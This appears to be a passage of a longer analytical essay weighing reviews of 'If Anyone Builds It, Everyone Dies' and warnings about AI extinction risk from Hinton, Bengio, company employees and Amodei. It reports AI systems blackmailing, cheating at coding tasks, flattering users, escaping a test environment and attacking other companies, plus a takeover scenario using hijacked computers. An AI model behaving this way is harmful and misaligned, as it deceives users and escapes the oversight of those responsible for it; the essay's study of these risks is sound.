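The table covers thirteen responses. Eleven appeared in newspapers and magazines for general readers, and the selection includes favourable reviews and the best-known hostile ones. The other two are longer critiques by people who know the arguments about AI risk well. One is Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. The other is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues.

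Journalists and essayists wrote most of the thirteen responses, so the responses don't show what machine-learning researchers think. The selection also favours prominent critics, so it can't show what share of all reviewers disliked the book. The table lists only the main objections in each response, and a reviewer may have made others in passing.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement* in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*. He summed up his review as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." David Shariatmadari (2025), the *Guardian*'s nonfiction books editor, reviewed it in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*.

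| Response | Overall view | Prominent objection | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Becker, *The Atlantic* | Hostile | No evidence-based scientific case; condescending and shallow | Missing evidence; tone |
| Barnett and colleagues, Mechanize's website | Hostile | Parables instead of evidence, and a theory nobody can test | Missing evidence; failure to update |
| Collier, *Asterisk* | Hostile | Same conclusion although AI technology changed completely | Failure to update |
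| Marcus, *The Times Literary Supplement* | Mixed | Extinction is possible but far from inevitable | Conclusion too strong |
| Jacob Aron, *New Scientist* | Hostile | Readable, but the argument is "fatally flawed" | Conclusion too strong |
| Steven Levy, *Wired* | Sceptical | Scenarios seem too bizarre, and the proposed remedy even less likely | Conclusion too strong; remedy |
| Ian Leslie, *The Observer* | Mixed | Superintelligence may not be imminent or deadly | Conclusion too strong |
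| Stephen Marche, *The New York Times* | Hostile | Reads like a Scientology manual | Tone |
| Grace Byron, *The Washington Post* | Mixed | An aggrieved polemic with vague instructions | Tone; remedy |
| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Hostile | Not a serious book, by a man known for blogging and fan fiction | Tone; standing |
| The Spectator | Hostile | The remedy could start a nuclear war, and the authors are outside their expertise | Remedy; standing |
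| Shariatmadari, *The Guardian* | Favourable | An earlier prediction of doom failed; not the scientific consensus | Standing, as forecasters |
| Tom Whipple, *The Times* | Favourable | None prominent; found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong | None |

Three of the thirteen reviews in the table object to something in the authors' record, but none objects that they have never published experiments on neural networks. The Spectator's reviewer complains that, on geopolitics, Yudkowsky and Soares often admit to stepping outside their expertise and then make "huge, confident recommendations" anyway. A record of deep-learning research would not answer that objection, because it would not give them expertise in geopolitics.

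Shariatmadari recalls Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He doesn't think this settles much, because someone who is overconfident, inconsistent and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. He also warns readers that they have every incentive to disbelieve the book.

Becker separates the two parts of source credibility, trustworthiness and expertise. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares earnest and says that, unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, they are not grifters but "just wrong". A month later he discussed the book with Dave Karpf in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, and they were much ruder. Karpf complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. Becker compared their style to a precocious teenager's and imagined a better world in which Yudkowsky had become a middling science-fiction writer. An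 objection to undefined terms is fair whoever wrote the book, but the conversation suggests that even the critic can find it hard to separate contempt for an author from objections to his argument.

The complaint that the book lacks evidence might also be an indirect complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's record, since people who had run experiments on neural networks would have had their own results to report. But Yudkowsky and Soares could have answered Becker without a laboratory by filling the book with other people's results, as a good science journalist would. They put much of this material in an online supplement, and including it in the book might have made the book longer and duller.

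### Confidence, style and authorship

Reviewers objected more often to the strength of the book's conclusion than to who had reached it. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them "above 95 percent". In passages of his review that Zvi quotes, Marcus agrees that an AI might go rogue, that nobody can yet make sure machines behave as people want, and that governments should be more concerned. But he objects that a superintelligence need not seek to eliminate everyone, and might lose if it tried.

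Marcus also thinks the book contains a statistical mistake. In its stories, an AI builds biological weapons, blackmails people who get in its way and goes unnoticed by the authorities, and he argues that each extra step makes the whole story less likely. Zvi replies that the AI in the book tries many plans at once and expects some to fail.

If, for illustration, a plan has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it works about 17% of the time, which fits Marcus's objection. If an AI has three such plans that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 42%, so Zvi has a point. But it would take 17 independent plans to reach 95%, and real plans might fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same difficult biology. Zvi also argues, correctly, that a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build the machine, but this supports only the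 milder claim.

Some sympathetic readers also find the book overconfident, including Zvi and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who calls it a "much-needed missing piece". A blogger called Nostream accepts that AI could cause extinction but puts the chance at 10% to 20%. None of these readers questions Yudkowsky's standing, so the book would probably have met some of the same resistance even if a famous neural-network researcher had written it.

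Even readers who agreed about the danger disagreed about the book's style. The reviewer for Transformer's *Book Review*, who thought the book should be a wake-up call, found it a chore to read, while Whipple thought parts of it resembled a thriller. Many chapters open with a parable. John Pressman, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky, took the parables as proof that the authors weren't serious, because an urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Zvi answered that people like Pressman don't appreciate how hard it is to reach readers who know nothing about the subject.

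The style was partly a strategy. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, describes two camps of people who worry about AI. The incrementalists think moderation keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might act on a blunt one. Each camp believes what it says and also thinks its approach is better public relations.

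In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for *The Atlantic* published shortly before the book, Wong (2025) thought that long reports with data, appendices and footnotes are harder to dismiss than brief statements. His example was *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might escape control within a few years. Soares told Wong that he was by then much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. If Wong is right, the book may have lost some credibility by putting its footnotes on a website, and readers could mistake that loss for a judgement on the authors' careers.

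Reviews of the book cannot separate the effects of its near-certainty, its parables and its two authors' names, because every reviewer encountered all three. A reviewer who was irritated by the book might have enjoyed it more if Hinton had written it, or if Yudkowsky had written it with a quieter title.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues make the most thorough case that the book lacks evidence. Their automation start-up, Mechanize, stands to lose a good deal from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand, yet their essay doesn't mention the two men's qualifications. They criticise the book's method as closer to theology than science, but warn outsiders that it would be unfair to dismiss everything Yudkowsky and Soares say by calling them religious leaders.

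Barnett and colleagues argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares predict what AI will do if developers build it with methods like today's, systems built with those methods ought to supply evidence. In the chapter that contains the book's main argument, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, and almost no research. They want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, and don't ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, which would be unreasonable.

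The book's online supplement gives six groups of real cases, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the behavior to expect from systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the vices on the list are thoroughly human, and note that Hitler was a person.

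The accusation that the theory can't be tested comes from how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI. They write that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The colleague could be, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave, and have since claimed that their theory always allowed for both.

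MIRI does not appear to have published an official reply, but people on forums did. The most detailed reply came from a LessWrong user, S.K., who copied out the essay and inserted objections. S.K. pointed to GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it online, behavior that is hard to attribute to a human drive. S.K. also argued that an AI with human drives would be little comfort, since people have committed genocide.

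Both sides probably infer too much from the six cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what a system's goals would be if it had far more power, and a chatbot's behaviour today doesn't settle that, whether it looks human or strange. The cases do show that developers released systems that behaved in unintended ways, which is a more modest point but still helps the book's argument.

Barnett and colleagues say the book's theory is untestable because it predicts nothing before the catastrophe. They also say it would most naturally predict that AIs are plotting to kill everyone now, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the second claim is right, the theory is testable and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the natural version of the theory fails and that the book relies instead on a version that can't fail. S.K. disputes the prediction itself, arguing that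 no current system could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying.

If S.K. is right, the good behaviour of today's chatbots provides almost no evidence about the book's theory. Suppose the chance of seeing no plots is 99% if the optimists are right and 95% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Someone who gave the theory a 10% chance would then lower it only to 9.6%. But by the same reasoning, well-behaved chatbots don't support the theory either, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other grounds for their near-certainty.

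Yudkowsky has argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which is the idea behind the comparison with Stockfish. But people can confidently predict that Stockfish will win because they have seen it and similar programs win many games, and nobody has that experience with superintelligence. Another defence is that if two theories agree about everything before the end, neither is more testable than the other. That is only partly right here, because someone who expects developers to keep fixing problems as they arise has made a prediction that next year's systems could refute. The Hugging Face hack that alarmed Engagious's focus groups happened after Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay. It was nothing like a plot to kill everyone, but anyone who expects developers to keep fixing problems has to explain it.

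The most technical dispute is about an analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the goals of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest, they argue, will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objected that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage often have it anyway.

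Experience of training networks would be most useful here, because the question is how closely a network's goals follow its training. Barnett and colleagues make a good point about the genome, but they then replace one analogy with another. Their example of a child who grows up to disapprove of interest is not experimental evidence, and neither are the examples of the peacock and the ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues' last objection is to the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see a long middle range between the two. Microsoft, for example, can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world, and AIs of comparable power would give people time to notice and correct problems.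 They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which language models became much more controllable because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems. A common reply is that, however useful practice on weak systems is, there will still be a first time when failure would be fatal.

### Whether the argument changed when the technology did

Collier's review also centres on that disagreement. Collier worries about superintelligence herself and calls Yudkowsky the founder of AI safety. She also says she is not the person best qualified to judge the book. She complains that its case is nearly twenty years old. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and concluded that its values would turn out alien. The book explains that developers now grow AI systems through training, but it reaches the same conclusion. Collier asks why the book spends so long on how training works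 if hand-written and trained systems lead to the same result.

She suspects that the authors use facts about present AI only when these help their case, and otherwise return to pure reasoning. They mention Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but not that developers have since made such open hostility very rare. She also notes that all five counter-arguments in chapter five, such as the idea that an AI might keep people as pets, were available in 2008.

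Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, replied at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Like Sabien, he thinks the danger doesn't depend on the architecture, but he gave several reasons for discussing a specific one. The first was that it "makes it clear that we know what we're talking about", or at least makes it harder to say that the authors don't understand modern AI. The others were that general readers know ChatGPT, and that current systems show how little developers understand about the inner workings of what they build.

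The first reason Harms, a MIRI employee, gives for including the technical chapters is to establish the authors' competence. This suggests that people at MIRI expect readers to doubt that competence, and it partly supports Collier, who had noticed that the passages weren't essential to the argument.

Harms also disputed her account of the history. As he remembers it, Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to write down the right values at all, not that programmers could write them down and only had to keep them stable. Another reader on the same forum said the argument has two layers. The older one concerns an AI whose goals change as it learns to reason better, a problem that careful design might have solved. Deep learning added the second, because training gives developers only indirect influence over a system's goals in the first place. In this reader's account, the argument did change, and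 the change made Yudkowsky more pessimistic.

Collier therefore goes too far in saying that nothing in MIRI's core story has changed. A critic can still ask whether any new technology would have made Yudkowsky more hopeful. The same reader remembered, but couldn't find, a post in which Yudkowsky called deep learning a small reason for hope, because models can reason in readable text, and a larger reason for fear, because nobody can read their internal numbers. If the memory is accurate, Yudkowsky was at least weighing evidence in both directions, which a habitual source would not do.

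A second dispute was about how quickly AI would improve. In the first version of her review, Collier wrote that everything in the book depends on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster until it surpasses humanity. Harms pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that the danger doesn't require an explosion. Collier conceded that her wording was inaccurate, and in the revised review she refers instead to a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability. Yudkowsky told her he didn't think his arguments depended on that either, but she disagreed.

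Collier also made the narrower claim that the story needs a sudden break between Sable and earlier systems. Sable's developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has found a way past its restraints. Collier argued that if its new abilities are only stronger versions of old ones, what developers learned from the old ones should help them contain it. Another participant replied that earlier systems in the story had already had similar thoughts but were not clever enough to act on them. The two also argued about whether Sable or its engineers had invented its private way of thinking. Collier admitted that she should have been more specific, since the engineers built an early form of it, but she cited a later page on which Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language.

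Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they might still have only one chance to deflect it. Collier answered that an AI doesn't become able to conquer the world at some particular level of intelligence. It would also have to solve practical problems, and the biologists she had asked were very sceptical that it could design working weapons without long rounds of experiments. She thinks there may be a wide range of systems that outdo human experts but can't defeat everyone, and that how people respond while those were the most capable systems would matter a great deal.

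By the end, the two sides were closer than the review had suggested. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. A participant who broadly defended the book agreed that it doesn't prove that extinction is certain. Harms wrote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

Nobody in the exchange argued from credentials, even though Collier had practically invited it. Harms quoted her claims one by one, asked her to correct him, and apologised for any anger that came through. This doesn't fit Bouchard's description of how Yudkowsky and his colleagues treat critics, though Harms is only one colleague, and the description was mainly of Yudkowsky.

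### Endorsers and technical readers

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* groups the book's endorsements by profession. The table lists some endorsers alongside other readers with relevant knowledge. Zvi collected most of those other readers' opinions.

| Reader | Field | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Endorsed the book, according to MIRI |
| Max Tegmark | Physics, with some research on neural networks | "The most important book of the decade" |
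| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Called it clear and compelling, and recommended it |
| Buck Shlegeris | Experimental research on AI safety | Liked the first two parts; would tell people to skip the third |
| Steven Byrnes | Theoretical research on AI safety | Agreed with about 90% of it |
| Michael Nielsen | Quantum computing; also wrote a textbook on neural networks | Five stars, but saw significant holes in the central argument |

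Bernanke won a Nobel Prize in economics and once ran the US Federal Reserve, so his endorsement may impress a legislator, but he has no more experience with neural networks than Soares. Publishers also print only praise, so a list of endorsements can't be used to estimate how many people in a field agree.

The reservations are more informative. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which does experiments on keeping AI systems under control, thought the book was the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. But he also thought it ignores important counter-arguments based on how much the world may change before anyone builds a superintelligence. He would skip the third part, which proposes a halt. Nielsen's main objection was that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could be destabilising or fatal, which strengthens the case against building one. Pressman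 agreed with most of the book's individual statements but thought alignment much easier than the authors do, though he still expected people to fail at it.

These readers disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard alignment is and what to do about it. In Zvi's summaries, none of them complains about the authors' lack of experiments. But most of them work on AI safety or have followed it for years, and had formed an opinion of Yudkowsky long before the book came out. Collier thinks most people in the field probably entered it because of him in some way. An ordinary machine-learning researcher, who might see only the title and two unfamiliar names, could easily react differently and might never read far enough to write a review.

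At least one reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing for family doctors in BJGP Life, conveys the seriousness of the threat by citing Hinton, who has a stronger record. The review gives his "gut" estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%, which is frightening but far below Yudkowsky's and Soares's own estimates.

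## Warnings from people with a deep-learning record

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have the deep-learning record that Yudkowsky and Soares lack, and both warn that AI could kill everyone. If machine-learning researchers discount Yudkowsky and Soares's book because of who wrote it, they should resist Hinton's and Bengio's warnings much less.

### Hinton's 10%

In December 2024, the month he collected his Nobel Prize, Hinton put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%, up from his earlier estimate of 10%. 444.hu's *Nőtt az esélye annak, hogy 30 éven belül kihal az emberiség* (2024) reported that he compared people living alongside a superintelligence to three-year-olds. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He wanted governments to regulate AI because he didn't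 trust the market to make large companies do enough safety research.

In September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether he would put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible figure.

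A 10% risk in the next decade is gloomier than Hinton's 2024 estimate of 10% to 20% over thirty years, which comes to about 3.5% to 7% per decade if spread evenly. It is also less firm, because Derbyshire supplied the number and Hinton only declined to reject it. Hinton had meanwhile shortened his timeline from 30–50 years, then to 10–20, and now to perhaps 10 or less.

Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) attributes the attention Hinton's warnings get to his being one of the field's architects and not an outside critic. That is a journalist's explanation, but the way his BBC interview came about supports it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned with a public warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* shows that Derbyshire was asking Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's prediction. The BBC went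 to Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to find out whether the prediction was reasonable, even though he had left Google three years earlier and people at Anthropic knew far more about the newest models.

These warnings get attention more easily than agreement. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, accused Hinton of frightening people without evidence. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody could calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development.

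Huang is partly right, although he has an obvious interest and isn't a machine-learning researcher. No experiment produced the 10%, as Hinton admits. Becker made a similar complaint about the book, as did Barnett and colleagues. The complaint applies to Hinton despite his decades of work on neural networks, because none of that work measured the chance of extinction.

Like Hinton, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave 10%, though for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and without his ten-year limit. A typical respondent would therefore find Hinton's estimate reasonable and Yudkowsky's 99.5% extreme, whether or not either man had won a prize.

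Hinton doesn't call himself a doomer. He told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that AI could still bring a bright future, although humanity might turn out to have been better off without it. But he can be as blunt as anyone at MIRI. In the same interview, summarized in 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he said he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks, don't care about them and want the money.

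### Bengio, who still does research

Bengio has a deep-learning record and has done technical work recently. He works at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, an AI institute, and runs LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts.

He has called the industry's present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He worries most about agency, as systems increasingly act in the world instead of only answering questions. He told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. That is twice the 10% that Hinton called reasonable, but the two numbers are hard to compare because "catastrophic" is broader than "kills everyone" and his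 estimate came three years before Hinton's.

At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whose deep-learning record equals Bengio's, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand, and that share fell by a few points during the debate.

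Soares, with no deep-learning record, raised his Harvard audience's average estimate by about six points. Comparing his result with Bengio's is poor evidence that a record is a handicap, because Soares faced one interviewer who raised counterarguments, while Bengio faced two determined opponents, one of whom had won the same prize. Bengio's debate does show that an eminent researcher can lose some of an audience's support when another eminent researcher answers him.

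The *International Business Times* article lists Bengio and Hinton alongside Yudkowsky and Coxon, and describes all its subjects as people who "helped build or police modern AI". A reader would have no reason to give Yudkowsky less weight than the two Turing Award winners. Like the book's publisher and some of its reviewers, the article largely leaves out the difference in their records.

### How LeCun and Ng reply

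LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so comparing their records can't settle their disagreement about whether AI is an existential threat. LeCun has dismissed the threat and said that AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". That claim about AI's benefits could be true even if Hinton is right about the danger.

His other replies are more direct. He makes the empirical objection that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough to take over from people. He also challenges the argument itself, saying that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Hinton and Yudkowsky would both appeal to instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a wish.

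Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught machine learning to a very large audience online, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was calling the worry premature, which left open whether the danger would ever be real. That objection is harder to make now that AI agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies.

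In October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied on social media that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit Ng's account.

Hinton's reply is weaker than it sounds, since he later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75. Still, a retired professor has little to gain from rules that hamper open-source software, so Ng's theory explains company lobbying much better than it explains Hinton's warnings. LeCun made the related complaint that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to restrict open research, which could be true even if the two men's warnings were sincere.

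In responding to Hinton and Bengio, neither LeCun nor Ng says that they don't understand neural networks. A deep-learning record therefore seems to protect people who warn about AI from the charge Bouchard made against Yudkowsky. Critics can still dispute their reasoning, evidence and timing, and who benefits.

A legislator also learns little by counting eminent researchers. Suppose she treats each of the three Turing Award winners like the selective source in the earlier example. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings each multiply her odds by 4, and LeCun's dismissal divides them by 4. The net effect is that of a single warning, which raises her estimate from 10% to 31%. If Hinton and Bengio influenced each other so much that they count as one source, LeCun's dismissal cancels their warnings and her estimate stays at 10%.

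### What each group was willing to sign

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Two shorter statements followed, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* gives the wording of both. Signatories of the first, in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories of the second, in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably.

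The table sorts signatories by the kind of record they had.

| Kind of signatory | May 2023: extinction is a global priority | October 2025: prohibit superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Has a deep-learning record, retired from research | Hinton | Hinton |
| Has a deep-learning record, still does research | Bengio | Bengio |
| Runs a leading AI company | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | None of these three |
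| Known for something else | Other public figures | Politicians, entrepreneurs and artists |

The two professors signed both statements, while the three company heads signed only the one that contained no specific request. Amodei and Hassabis also have strong research records, so this isn't a split between technical and non-technical people. The company heads probably didn't sign in 2025 because a prohibition would stop their companies from building what they are trying to build, but a legislator could easily conclude from their absence that they had become less worried.

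The press also described the second statement loosely. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) named only those two researchers in its headline, although hundreds of people had signed. It reported a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that does many tasks better than humans. Such AI would be much less capable than superintelligence, so some readers will have thought that Hinton and Bengio wanted to suspend more work than they had asked to.

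### Warnings from inside the companies

People with the most recent experience of frontier systems issued a joint warning, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Only employees of companies that build such systems could sign, which excluded Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later.

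Many of the signatories have impressive records. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on one of the networks that began the deep-learning boom. John Schulman, Sam Bowman and Joe Carlsmith, three of the eight authors whose work Gates and Burns showed to researchers in 2022, also signed. Carlsmith, the philosopher who came last in that ranking, is now a member of Anthropic's technical staff. But the "over 1,100 employees" who signed are not all researchers. They include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, and 267 of the names are hidden.

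The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in case anyone needs them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that this is neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

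Others took positions much closer to MIRI's. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Michael Tontchev, an engineer who leads work on a safety-testing platform at Meta, compared superintelligence to a chess opponent that you won't outsmart and wrote, "You will just lose." Sabien used almost the same comparison in defence of Yudkowsky. The comparison would suit an experiment, which nobody has run, on whether readers judge the same argument differently when it carries Tontchev's name instead of Sabien's.

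Signatures from different companies also deserve different weights, because a signature is better evidence of real worry when the signer risks something by giving it. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee therefore risked little by signing and may even have felt some pressure to do so. The hidden names suggest that a good many people did see a risk.

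Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and insisted that the fear was genuine and "not a marketing stunt". On the measures in the earlier table, he is Hinton's opposite, with very recent technical experience but no famous contributions.

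Coxon's warning was still taken seriously. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation had made safety concerns mainstream. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI, said publicly that Coxon was "correct" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. This suggests that people can believe an unknown researcher who has seen the work himself and gives up a job to talk about it. Coxon's timing was also much better than Yudkowsky's had been for most of twenty years, because OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before.

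### Amodei's essay and his company's shares

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. Amodei worked on large language models at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and his current job gives him access to the newest systems.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes two developments that persuaded Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. AI had begun helping to build its own successors across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

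He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, for which they would need an exemption from US antitrust law.
3. Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

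Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this isn't a moratorium. Amodei also rejects the theory behind the book's near-certainty. In a January 2026 essay, he described the idea that an AI would focus obsessively on one narrow goal as a hidden assumption. A commenter in the forum discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that it was "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. So Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about the step in the argument that depends most on how training works.

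The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who head rival companies, responded to the September essay by agreeing on the need for a slower pace, and that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives.

Dave Karpf complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never define intelligence. A year later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. He didn't accuse Amodei of ignorance, and he was willing to grant that Amodei's concern might be sincere.

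It isn't obvious whether Amodei's warnings help or hurt him financially. A slowdown that bound every company could protect Anthropic's lead, and a warning that AI is dangerously powerful might impress investors. But the slowdown could also reduce the growth those investors are paying for, and admitting to safety incidents just before a share sale is an unusual way to attract them. A legislator should probably still count the essay as evidence, but give it less weight than the same words from someone with no shares. Amodei's promise to let outsiders publish unfavourable findings would be more useful to her than his record or his sincerity, because she could check whether he keeps it.

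Amodei published a second essay later in the year, which drew criticism from the other direction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Barnett and colleagues had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's case for the opposite conclusion.

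### A paper about an intelligence explosion

Later in September 2026, researchers from universities, companies and policy institutes published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Hinton and Bengio were co-authors, as were Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. So was Andrew Barto, who won a Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward.

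They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research, one developer could direct the equivalent of millions of leading human researchers. They think preliminary evidence suggests that better software alone could cause such an explosion, and that people could lose control of the resulting systems. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, they want governments to require openness about automated research, find ways to limit the speed of development, and prepare for a possible explosion.

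In the argument between Collier and MIRI, Collier thought the book's case depended on a sudden jump in ability and doubted that it would come. People with some of the strongest records in deep learning now say that a jump is plausible enough for governments to prepare for it. They support that step of the case, but they don't say that a jump is certain or endorse the book's conclusion that everyone would be killed.

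News coverage of the paper focused on its famous authors. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI is the first author, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, introduced the paper as a warning from Hinton, Bengio and "scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic". Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, called the authors "AI pioneers". HotNews.ro called Hinton and Bengio the godfathers of AI and noted that LeCun, the third godfather, hadn't taken part. The same paper by Chan and a few policy researchers would almost certainly have had less coverage.

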